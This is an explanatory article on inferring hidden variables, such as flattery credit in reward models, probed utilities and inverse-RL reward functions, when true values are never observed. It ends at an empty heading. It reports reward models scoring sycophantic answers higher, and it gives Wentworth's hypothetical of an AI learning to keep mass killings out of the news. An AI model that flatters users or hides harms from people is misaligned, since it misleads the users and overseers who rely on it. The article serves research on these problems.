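# Recovering hidden variables from reward models and internal states when their true values are never observed

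## Latent variables, reward models and internal states

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that researchers must infer from other data. Economists, for example, infer how much a shopper values each product from what the shopper buys. In research on AI systems, the latent variable may be what a person values, what a scoring network rewards, or what a language model represents while it processes a sentence. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of autonomous driving, where engineers can record everything an expert driver does but not the value function that makes one manoeuvre better than another. Researchers usually also lack ground truth, meaning true values against which to score an estimate.

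A toy example is enough to introduce most of the ideas. Suppose raters read a chatbot's responses and give each one a score. The score is the sum of the response's quality and some extra credit that comes from the raters' taste for flattery. For a response $y$,

$$S(y) = Q(y) + F(y),$$

where $Q$ is quality and $F$ is the credit for flattery. An analyst sees only $S$. A high score may come from a good answer, or from a mediocre answer that opens by telling the user how perceptive the question was, and nothing in the number separates them.

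Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often reward models score sycophantic responses higher. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. The researchers could tell which responses were sycophantic because the questions had known answers. Comments on a user's poem have no known answer to be checked against, so the effect of flattery can't be separated from the rest of the score in this way.

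Real raters' judgments are also more complicated than a sum of two terms. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the responses were in three datasets of human preference judgments. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. But the gap was often largest where the user was right, and agreement in those cases is hardly flattery. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So $F$ depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Separating flattery from warranted agreement also requires ground truth about the user's claim, which tends to be missing.

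### From raters to a reward model

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and researchers use it to describe what an agent is trying to achieve. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the response, so the raters' $S$ is a reward function. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on comparisons by humans or another AI to produce such a number for any response.

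Developers usually work from comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to put a figure on one. The standard bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

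Equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability that a network assigns to the recorded choices is called its likelihood, so this procedure is called maximum likelihood.

If $r$ is replaced by $Q + F$, the formula depends only on the difference between two values of $Q + F$, and a perfectly trained reward model reproduces this sum. An analyst who has the network can therefore compute $Q + F$ for any response, but cannot get $Q$ alone.

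Many analysts go further than picking the most likely candidate and put probabilities on all of them. The prior is the probability that each candidate has before the data come in. Somebody might think, say, that quality varies a great deal between responses and that flattery adds only a little. The posterior is the probability that each candidate has afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, use it in the usual form, with $\theta$ for a candidate and $D$ for the data:

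$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The first factor in the numerator is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, each candidate $\theta$ splits every score into quality and flattery. Two splits with the same sums have the same likelihood, so even a million ratings don't change the analyst's prior odds between them.

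### What unlimited data would settle

In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested a way to find out in advance whether more observations could help. Manski (2026) describes it for philosophers of science in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The method is to assume that we know the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if we had collected infinitely many of them, and ask what we still could not work out. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification, which concerns what can be learned from data, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn it.

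In the example the total $S$ is identifiable and its parts are not. Take any function $h$ of the response, add it to quality and subtract it from flattery:

$$Q'(y) = Q(y) + h(y), \qquad F'(y) = F(y) - h(y).$$

Every score stays where it was. The pairs $(Q', F')$ that one can build this way form an equivalence class, the set of answers that predict exactly the same data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define identifiability "up to" such a class: the data tell you which class you are in, but not which member of it is true. (With comparisons in place of scores a little more slips away, since adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison.)

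An analyst can learn something about a quantity without identifying it exactly. For example, an analyst who observes the scores and makes the fairly weak assumption that flattery never lowers them can treat each response's score as an upper bound on its quality. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys a branch of econometrics that works this way, reporting the range of values consistent with the data instead of adding assumptions until only one value remains, as older practice did.

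### Three sources of error

An estimate of quality can be wrong because there is too little data, because no amount of the same kind of data could determine the answer, or because the model is wrong. Ordinary error bars account only for the first.

The familiar problem is too little data. Raters are inconsistent, so a response that three people scored may look better than it is by luck. With three hundred raters, most of the luck averages out. Manski calls this statistical imprecision, and it vanishes as the sample grows. Theorists often set it aside to study the problems that remain. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, take the true choice probabilities as known and then ask what reward a learner would end up with.

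Some questions cannot be settled by collecting more of the same data. In a missing-data problem of the kind Manski discusses, suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of those who answer say yes. With no information about the people who didn't answer, the share of yes in the population could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Surveying ten times as many people leaves this interval as wide as before, because a fifth of the added people don't answer either. A different kind of data can help. In the flattery example, the analyst might have the raters score each response twice, once as written and once with the compliments removed. If removing the compliments doesn't change quality, which is itself an assumption, the drop in score measures $F$.

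The remaining problem is a misspecified model, which is one that matches the real data-generating process at no setting of its parameters. Steinhardt's example is a straight line fitted to points on a parabola. Even with thousands of points and hardly any noise, the slope depends on which stretch of the parabola the points came from. The same problem can arise with raters. Suppose an analyst assumes that flattery raises the score in proportion to the number of compliments, and that the rest of the score reflects quality. If the raters also like long responses, the model will attribute the effect of length to quality, or partly to flattery if longer responses tend to contain more compliments.

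Lei and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated heart cells. They treated one published model of a human heart muscle cell as the truth, generated noisy voltage traces from it, and fitted a second, closely related model to the traces to recover eight parameters, each the strength of an electrical current. The fit was excellent, and the fitted model also predicted the cell's behaviour at twice the pacing rate, a standard validation test. Yet none of the eight estimates was close to its true value, and the posterior was very narrow around the wrong values. When they simulated a drug that blocks most of one current, the true cell's electrical pulse grew modestly longer, while the fitted cell failed to return to its resting voltage at all. As a control, they fitted the correct model to its own data and recovered parameters very close to the truth, which showed that the method and data were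 adequate and that the errors came from the second model's equations.

When a model is misspecified, its estimate usually still converges as data accumulate, but to the pseudo-true value. This is the parameter setting that brings the model closest to the real process, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The posterior variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, just as it would for a correct model. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that this closest setting may not be meaningful, particularly when the data contain outliers, to which the divergence is very sensitive. More data therefore reduces only the error that comes from having too little of it. It doesn't settle questions that the data cannot decide, and it narrows the posterior of a wrong model without correcting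 the model.

More data fixes neither non-identifiability nor misspecification, and reducing one can worsen the other, which is a large part of why this kind of inference is hard. The compliment-counting rule above made the split between quality and flattery identifiable, but it also made the model false. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a pattern Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Relaxing the assumptions can in turn make the parameters unidentifiable. Lei and colleagues describe repairing a misspecified model by adding a flexible correction term to account for errors in the equations. If the term is flexible enough, some correction will fit the data for any parameter values, so the data can no longer identify the parameters.

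### From outputs and from inside

Researchers look for hidden quantities in two places. One is the system's outputs, which include the actions an agent takes, the options it prefers, and the scores a reward model produces. Everything said so far about raters concerns outputs.

The other place is inside the network. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, until the last layer produces the output. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations. It is usually linear, with the form $w^\top a + b$, where $a$ is the list of activations and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training. If the toy reward model computes quality and flattery separately and adds them near the end, a probe could read $F$ from the activations before the addition. But the network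 may not compute them separately, because the training objective depends only on the sum.

Some studies combine the two routes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities, numbers for how much a language model favours each outcome, to the model's choices between pairs of outcomes, and then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from hidden states. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 6,000 tasks. They offered a model two tasks at a time, recorded which one it carried out, fitted a utility to each task by maximum likelihood, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each task's prompt. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also beat a baseline that used only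 a separate encoding of the task's text, which suggests that its predictions relied on more than the topic.

These are strong results, but the probe's target was utilities inferred from choices, and those utilities are themselves estimates of a latent variable. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the inferred utilities is evidence that both reflect something stable in the model. If the utility model misdescribes how choices arise, though, the probe will learn the wrong utilities.

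High accuracy can also result from the order in which a test presents its options. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small network on a language model's hidden states to tell which of two replies a person had preferred, and at first reported 95.2% accuracy. The test had always presented the preferred reply first. When the replies were swapped, accuracy fell to 19.2%, because in about three quarters of the pairs the network favoured whichever reply came first. Scoring every pair in both orders and averaging the two scores gave 64.7% accuracy, so the network recovered some information about preference, but much less than the original figure implied.

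A model can predict the observed data well and still get the latent values wrong. Every model in an equivalence class predicts those data equally well, and a misspecified model can predict them almost as well from false values. The same problem arises inside a network. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents two models whose output distributions nearly coincide but whose internal representations are highly dissimilar. Joshi and colleagues give the simplest explanation, which is that any invertible transformation of the internal coordinates leaves the training loss unchanged if the next stage undoes it. A coordinate that looks like "speech" in one solution may therefore be a blend of speech and music in another, equally good solution.

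Retrained networks often arrive at similar representations, but this similarity doesn't show that the representations match real components of the process that generated the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two properties. Statistical identifiability means that training leads to the same representation every time, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches a real component of the data-generating process, and proving it requires a further assumption about that process. For example, ten retrained reward models could all contain the same internal direction, which anyone would readily label flattery, even though in all ten it was half flattery and half length.

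## Defining the hidden quantity and what would count as recovering it

An analyst who labels an internal direction "flattery" when half of it reflects response length has made a mistake if flattery exists independently of the label. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) describe this condition for psychological tests in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. If a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence, the statistics of testing give a probability that the ranking is wrong. That probability makes sense only if John and Jane have true positions that could differ from the ranking. Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the tester constructs intelligence should speak of determining a parameter rather than estimating it.

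Some hidden quantities are facts that somebody could check with some effort. Others exist only as variables that a person or a machine uses. For still others, there is no fact until someone picks a definition.

### Facts, variables in a model, and definitions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune to show that a variable is latent for a particular observer at a particular time. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it by telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Similarly, the size of an object that a drone senses by laser is hidden from the drone, but someone could measure it with a tape measure. Recovering such a quantity means estimating it closely, and a few expensive checks against the true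 value show how close a method's estimates usually are.

In an example from the same authors, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about sunshine, which the reports don't list. An honest AI with a poor model of the weather can report its belief accurately and still be wrong about whether the sun shone. A researcher who wants to recover that belief therefore can't score the answers against measurements of sunshine. Recovering the belief means finding the variable the AI actually uses, including its errors.

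Socioeconomic status, an example from Borsboom and colleagues, is defined as a summary of income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises a person's status, but the causation doesn't run the other way. Researchers can choose weights for the three ingredients that predict health well, but they can't check those weights against a true hidden status, because none exists. By contrast, psychologists treat dominance as a trait that causes people to agree that they would make a good military leader.

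We can't tell what kind of quantity a hidden variable is from how well a model fits the data. If people toss coins and a psychologist records the results as test answers, the answers fit the Rasch model perfectly, although this standard model assumes that a single underlying ability drives all the answers. We also can't tell from the fit what form the variable takes. A model in which people differ by degree on five personality traits implies the same means and covariances as one that sorts them into six types.

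The earlier chatbot example contains all three kinds. Someone can look up whether the user's factual claim is false. Any credit that raters give for flattery exists in how they judge. The "quality" of comments on a poem may have no definite value until the analyst says what good comments should do.

### A fitted variable called "utility"

Much of the trouble comes from mistaking a variable in a fitted model for the thing it is named after. Steinhardt works through this with a model that economists use for shopping. The purchase $y$ depends on recorded circumstances $x$, such as the price and the shopper's age, by way of an unobserved utility $z$:

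$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(y \mid z)\,p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

The analyst adjusts $\theta$ until the left-hand side matches the purchases, then reports the fitted model's $z$ as what shoppers want. Steinhardt calls this a notational sleight of hand, because the purchases constrain only the sum and the analyst supplies the word "utility". The procedure converges on the right distribution for $z$ if the model is correct and some technical conditions hold, but it may not if the model is wrong. The shoppers may not even have preferences that a utility function can represent.

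Leonard Savage proved that any agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rational choice acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, so an analyst can always fit a utility and beliefs to such an agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that the fitted beliefs reproduce the choices but show nothing about what the agent has learned about its real environment.

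Steinhardt gives the example of a shop where people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. In a hypothetical version, a shopper's utility for iced tea is two points higher than for hot tea on warm days and two points lower on cool days. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the shopper picks iced tea 88% of the time when it is warm and 12% when it is cool. If half the days are warm, the analyst sees iced tea chosen half the time and infers a utility gap of zero, even though the shopper is never indifferent. If 70% of days are warm, the same shopper picks iced tea about 65% of the time, and the estimated gap is 0.63.

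Omitting temperature from the model can push the estimated utilities closer together. It might instead leave the analyst more uncertain about everyone's utilities, or lead the analyst to attribute the effect of temperature to a recorded variable that happens to rise with it, and conclude, for example, that people who buy sunscreen have a lasting taste for iced tea. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all these in practice. Getting utilities right matters more in timber auctions, where economists need them to predict bids under different rules.

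### Good predictions in settings that never happened

Steinhardt proposes still judging a value for the latent variable by its predictions, but across many counterfactual settings (ways the world could have been), not just the setting that produced the data. The utility gap of zero predicts well in the original shop but poorly in a heatwave, when it predicts that the shopper will buy iced tea 50% of the time and the actual figure is 88%.

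In the weather-reading example, the criterion distinguishes the station's report from the actual weather, even though the two agree on ordinary days. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An AI that predicts the report will keep answering "no wind", while one that estimates the actual weather and has information about the fault will use the other readings, even if both gave the same answers when the gauge worked.

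If a fitted variable meets the standard, every aspect of it that is measurable in some counterfactual setting must match reality. For a utility function, this includes every aspect that could lead to a specific action in at least one of the settings. The analyst could also predict the effect of an intervention, such as a new auction design, if the settings included that intervention.

Richens and Everitt (2024) give this some formal support in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that an agent that performs nearly optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. The theorem concerns the environment's causal structure, though, not anybody's values.

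Even so, much remains undetermined. Aspects of a utility function that never affect any action can take any value. Researchers also have to choose the settings. A commenter on Steinhardt's post observed that siblings' eye colours correlate almost everywhere though neither causes the other, so a wide range of natural settings can leave a causal question open unless it includes the right intervention. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model for this, because nobody observes the counterfactuals. Researchers can stage some of them as tests, but they depend on assumptions for the rest. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, given its past behaviour and the assumption that a world model guides it, and they present these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from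 behaviour alone.

### Thin data or a wrong model?

Another reader objected to blaming misspecification, suggesting that wrong latent values may always come from data that are too few or not varied enough. Even a correctly specified model with many parameters can classify its data well and still fail when someone perturbs the inputs.

The iced-tea example partly supports this. The analyst could repair the model by adding an unobserved variable for the weather, so that one of the model's settings matches the real process. But records of single purchases can't distinguish a shopper with strong tastes that flip with the weather from one who is always indifferent, because both buy iced tea half the time. Even with a correct model, the analyst needs temperature readings to tell them apart.

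But the objection doesn't hold in general. The heart-cell traces of Lei and colleagues were rich enough to recover the parameters with the correct model, yet fitting the wrong model still gave false values.

Another participant in the same discussion thought a capable learner would simply try other models until one fit, as a person would after seeing a straight line fitted to a parabola. That works when the misfit is visible, but in the original shop a gap of zero predicts the purchases perfectly, so there is no misfit to see. It's also unclear how far the search would have to go with people. One sceptical reader wondered whether a perfectly predictive model of a person would have to include every neuron.

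### The pointers problem

The difficulty discussed so far lies in the analyst's model, but Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that a worse one lies in how the person whose values the analyst is trying to learn models the world. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear, so their values are functions of latent variables in their own world models. For example, someone can want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily and never find out whether that is true. People can even want ghosts to be happy, though it's hard to say what would satisfy that wish, since ghosts don't exist.

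Wentworth sets this out for an idealised person who picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid a],$$

where $X$ stands for the variables in that person's own model, most of them unobserved. Suppose $u$ is a sum of terms $f_i(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$. Then the choice depends on $f_3$ alone, since the other terms are the same whatever the person does. How much the person values the happiness of strangers they can't affect leaves no trace in their behaviour, even without a single bias or slip. An analyst could ask what the person would do with the power to help those strangers, but would then have to assume that such power leaves the person's values as they were.

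A learner that ignores all this can fail badly. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Mass killings take place in some of the worlds, but the pictures show them only where the news covered them. The person ranks the worlds with visible killings low, and the AI learns to keep killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can't foresee all the consequences, and they have no opinion about actions that are missing from their model of the world, as genetic engineering would be for a premodern farmer.

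The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth offers it partly as a reply to Steinhardt. Engineers can improve their own model, but they can't choose the person's. If an AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes, and if it uses a better one, the variables the person cares about may not be defined in it.

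de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had treated a close relative of the problem, in which a single agent replaces its own model. The utility $U$ applies to states of the old model, so de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and uses $U \circ \phi$. The map may be probabilistic. Suppose the old model knows only "well", worth 1, and "ill", worth 0, and the new one adds "infected without symptoms". If $\phi$ treats this state as 60% well, it is worth 0.6. De Blanc wants the structure of the two models to determine the map, whatever labels the states carry. That is a reasonable demand, but whether a silent infection counts as illness may be exactly the sort of thing the person has views about.

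*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one agent's hidden variable can safely be translated into another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which accounts for all the dependence between the observations. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when either observation alone determines hers. The standard example is temperature in a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about another.

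The proof is short. Bob's variable accounts for all the dependence between the two observations, so it must determine any information that both carry, including Alice's variable. Conversely, Bob could have used either observation as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be a function of each. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. For example, if the two observations are batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin, the side the coin favours usually translates because either batch reveals it, but the exact bias is not guaranteed to.

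This result solves part of the pointers problem, for concepts that leave the same evidence in many places. It guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it in a real network. It doesn't help with the missing person's happiness, which may leave no evidence anywhere the searcher can look.

### Learning values or defining them

Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* uses two questions to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which a probe could in principle have looked for. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. What happened in the match is already known, and the remaining uncertainty is whether "won" means the official result or a win within the rules.

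Researchers often say that humans have a true reward $R$ and that their procedure $P$ estimates it. In most cases, Armstrong argues, they have only proposed $P$ as a definition of human values, because nobody has shown that $R$ exists in the way the teapot might. The wording affects the research. Someone who believes in $R$ will treat a strange output as estimation error and try to make $P$ converge better. Someone who sees a definition will ask whether it is a good one, much as one might ask whether defining victory by the official result leaves too much room for fouls that the referee misses. Armstrong thinks this is the better question even if a true $R$ exists, because nobody has defined it well enough to converge on. (Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from how rationally the person pursues them.)

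Some theories of choice do not assume a true value. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms assume that no common scale exists for comparing two people's pleasures. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice puts the ratio of her pleasure to Bob's at 2, and Bob puts it at 0.5. They take turns moving their ratios closer until they agree. If they settle on 1.2, Alice gets the cookie, and if they settle on 0.9, Bob does. The agreed ratio is a convention rather than an estimate of a true exchange rate, so neither outcome is a mistake about that rate. A convention can still be bad, for example when two people agree that robbing a bank would benefit them both.

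The philosopher Richard Pettigrew recommends that a person whose values change over time decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. For example, saving 15% of income might be worth 10 to the future self, 6 to the present self and 3 to the past self, while saving 10% might be worth 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% scores higher, 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self gets half the weight and the other two share the rest equally, saving 15% scores higher, 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew suggests what to consider in setting the weights, such as how much a past self sacrificed, but gives no formula. Abram Demski goes further and would have AI systems keep revising the standard itself, starting from judgments that people supply and treating no version as final. An AI built on any of these ideas would have no hidden number to recover, though it could still behave well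 or badly.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defends the opposite view, that beliefs about a person's values can be right or wrong. Harry Potter doesn't exist, yet readers can hold false beliefs about him because thousands of pages fit together as descriptions of one boy. The essay proposes that a person's values are real in the same way, to the extent that the reward signals in the person's brain compress well as the output of one consistent valuation. That they do compress well is an empirical claim and could be false. The proposal also explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, people who believe they want power by any means may find that they feel squeamish whenever it means stepping on others, and conclude that they would always have felt that way.

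The hard cases are those where two descriptions compress the signals about equally well. For example, rats normally find strong salt unpleasant, but they find it rewarding when they are short of salt. This could mean that their values changed, or that they valued a steady internal balance all along. The reply in the discussion was to choose the shorter description. That rule is usable once someone has chosen a language for measuring length, but this choice looks a lot like the definition that Armstrong says is unavoidable. Still, the difficulty of finding values doesn't show that there are none. If there were no fact about what people want, there would also be no fact about whether an AI had misread what they want.

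Experience can test much of what people call their values. For example, someone who expects to hate living alone could find out by doing it for a year. But no such test can show how much weight a person should give their future self relative to their present one. Error bars on a study's estimate of that weight measure only how consistent the study's procedure is.

### Questions to answer before any inference

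Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the exact quantity they are after before they choose a method. In a pilot study they went through 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For the flattery example, an analyst would need answers to at least these questions:

1. Whose variable is it? "Flattery" could mean a taste the raters have, the credit a reward model gives, or something the network represents internally. These can differ, and evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the others.
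2. What would make an answer false? If a costly check exists, such as asking raters to score the same response without its compliments, the analyst can plan to run it on a sample. If nothing could count against the answer, it is a definition and the analyst should defend it as one.
3. Where does the answer have to hold? An estimate that only ranks responses like those in the training data faces a lower bar than one meant to predict what happens after developers penalise flattery.
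4. Which ambiguities are harmless? Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes can tolerate any invertible linear remixing of the internal coordinates. Steering a model's behaviour needs at least the group of coordinates that belongs to the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates.
5. What can the analyst do to the system? Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet tells them apart. An analyst who can read scores but can't change the responses may be in the position of someone without a magnet.

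## Working out which reward functions behaviour can determine

Suppose an analyst has answered those questions and is looking for the reward function that a particular agent really has. The analyst knows the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, knows exactly how it turns rewards into choices, and can watch it for as long as necessary. Even then, the analyst can't recover the reward function from behaviour. Nobody could assume all this about a person, and an agent whose rationality is unknown raises further problems.

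### An agent that usually picks the better action

The standard model of an agent acting over time is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The probability of each new state depends only on $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it picks each action in each state.

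A noisily optimal agent picks better actions more often, but not always:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the value of an action, including its immediate reward and everything that follows, and $V$ is the value of being in a state. When there are two actions, the middle formula is the Bradley–Terry model with $Q$ in place of the reward.

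Economists and machine learning researchers arrived at these equations separately, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists call the subject dynamic discrete choice. They assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that its choices look random because it responds to temporary circumstances the analyst can't see. Machine learning researchers call the subject inverse reinforcement learning, and usually assume that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts give every sequence of states and actions the same probability if the hidden circumstances follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution. In that case, behaviour can't show which account is right.

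With unlimited data the analyst can count how often the agent picks each action in each state, and so learn the policy exactly. Taking logarithms of the middle formula then gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

The analyst therefore learns how much better one action is than another in the same state. But $Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value of where the action leads, and the policy doesn't show how much comes from each.

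### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping, and it leaves the policy as it was. To see why, suppose that under the new reward the value of each state is $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. Then the worth of an action is

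$$Q'(s,a) = r'(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The value of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. The value of the state also falls by $\Phi(s)$, as supposed. Since the equations have only one solution, it must be these shifted values.

When the agent moves to $s'$, the added terms increase its reward by $\gamma\Phi(s')$. One step later they subtract $\Phi(s')$, which is worth exactly $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when discounted by one step. These amounts cancel, so no route through the states lets the agent gain from the added terms.

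For example, suppose an agent has two states, A and B, and two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always work. Going to the state it is already in means staying there. The discount factor is 0.9, and landing in B pays 1 whether the agent comes from A or stays. Both states offer the same prospects, so the only difference between the actions is the payment of 1, and the agent goes to B 73% of the time. Now let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$. The new rewards are:

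- entering B: $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 10$
- staying in B: $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$
- leaving B: $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$
- staying in A: $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$

An agent with these rewards also goes to B 73% of the time from either state. Entering B now gives a reward of 10, but the value of being in B is 10 lower, or 9 lower after discounting, so the advantage of going there is again 1. Under the original rewards the agent likes being in B, whereas under the new ones it enjoys arriving, gets nothing from staying, and hates to leave. Someone deciding whether to keep the agent in B for its own good would want to know which is true, but could not find out by watching it move between A and B.

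### The identification theorem

Shaping turns out to be the only freedom left in this model. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the machine learning version. The core of the argument takes one line. The choice formula implies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ gives

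$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Any reward that fits the policy must have this form. Conversely, Cao and colleagues show that replacing $V$ with any function of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy and has that function as its value function. Any two such rewards differ by potential shaping, so the equivalence class is exactly the set of shaped versions of the true reward.

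Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free. In the two-state example there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, and the two missing numbers are $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions, where the rewards of state-action pairs that the agent never visits are also free.

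Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest member of the class, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. An analyst can write this reward down without any modelling, and it always fits the behaviour perfectly. It describes an agent that ignores the future and chooses actions for their immediate reward. Under this reward, someone who saves for thirty years to buy a house does so because they like making deposits.

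The table lists four of the rewards that fit the two-state agent. Each of them makes it go to B 73% of the time.

| What the reward describes | Stay in A | A to B | Stay in B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in B pays | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entering B pays and leaving costs | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Being in B pays, whatever the agent does next | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

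All of these numbers are in units of the agent's noise. Doubling both the agent's rewards and its noise would leave its behaviour unchanged, so researchers usually fix the noise level and measure rewards relative to it.

The noise in the agent's choices helps the analyst. A perfectly optimal version of the agent would go to B every time, whether the reward there was 1 or 1,000. Its behaviour would even be consistent with a reward that is the same for every action, because every action would then be optimal. A noisy agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward, so the frequency of its mistakes is evidence of how large the rewards are. This inference depends on the noise having the assumed form.

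### Observations that narrow the class

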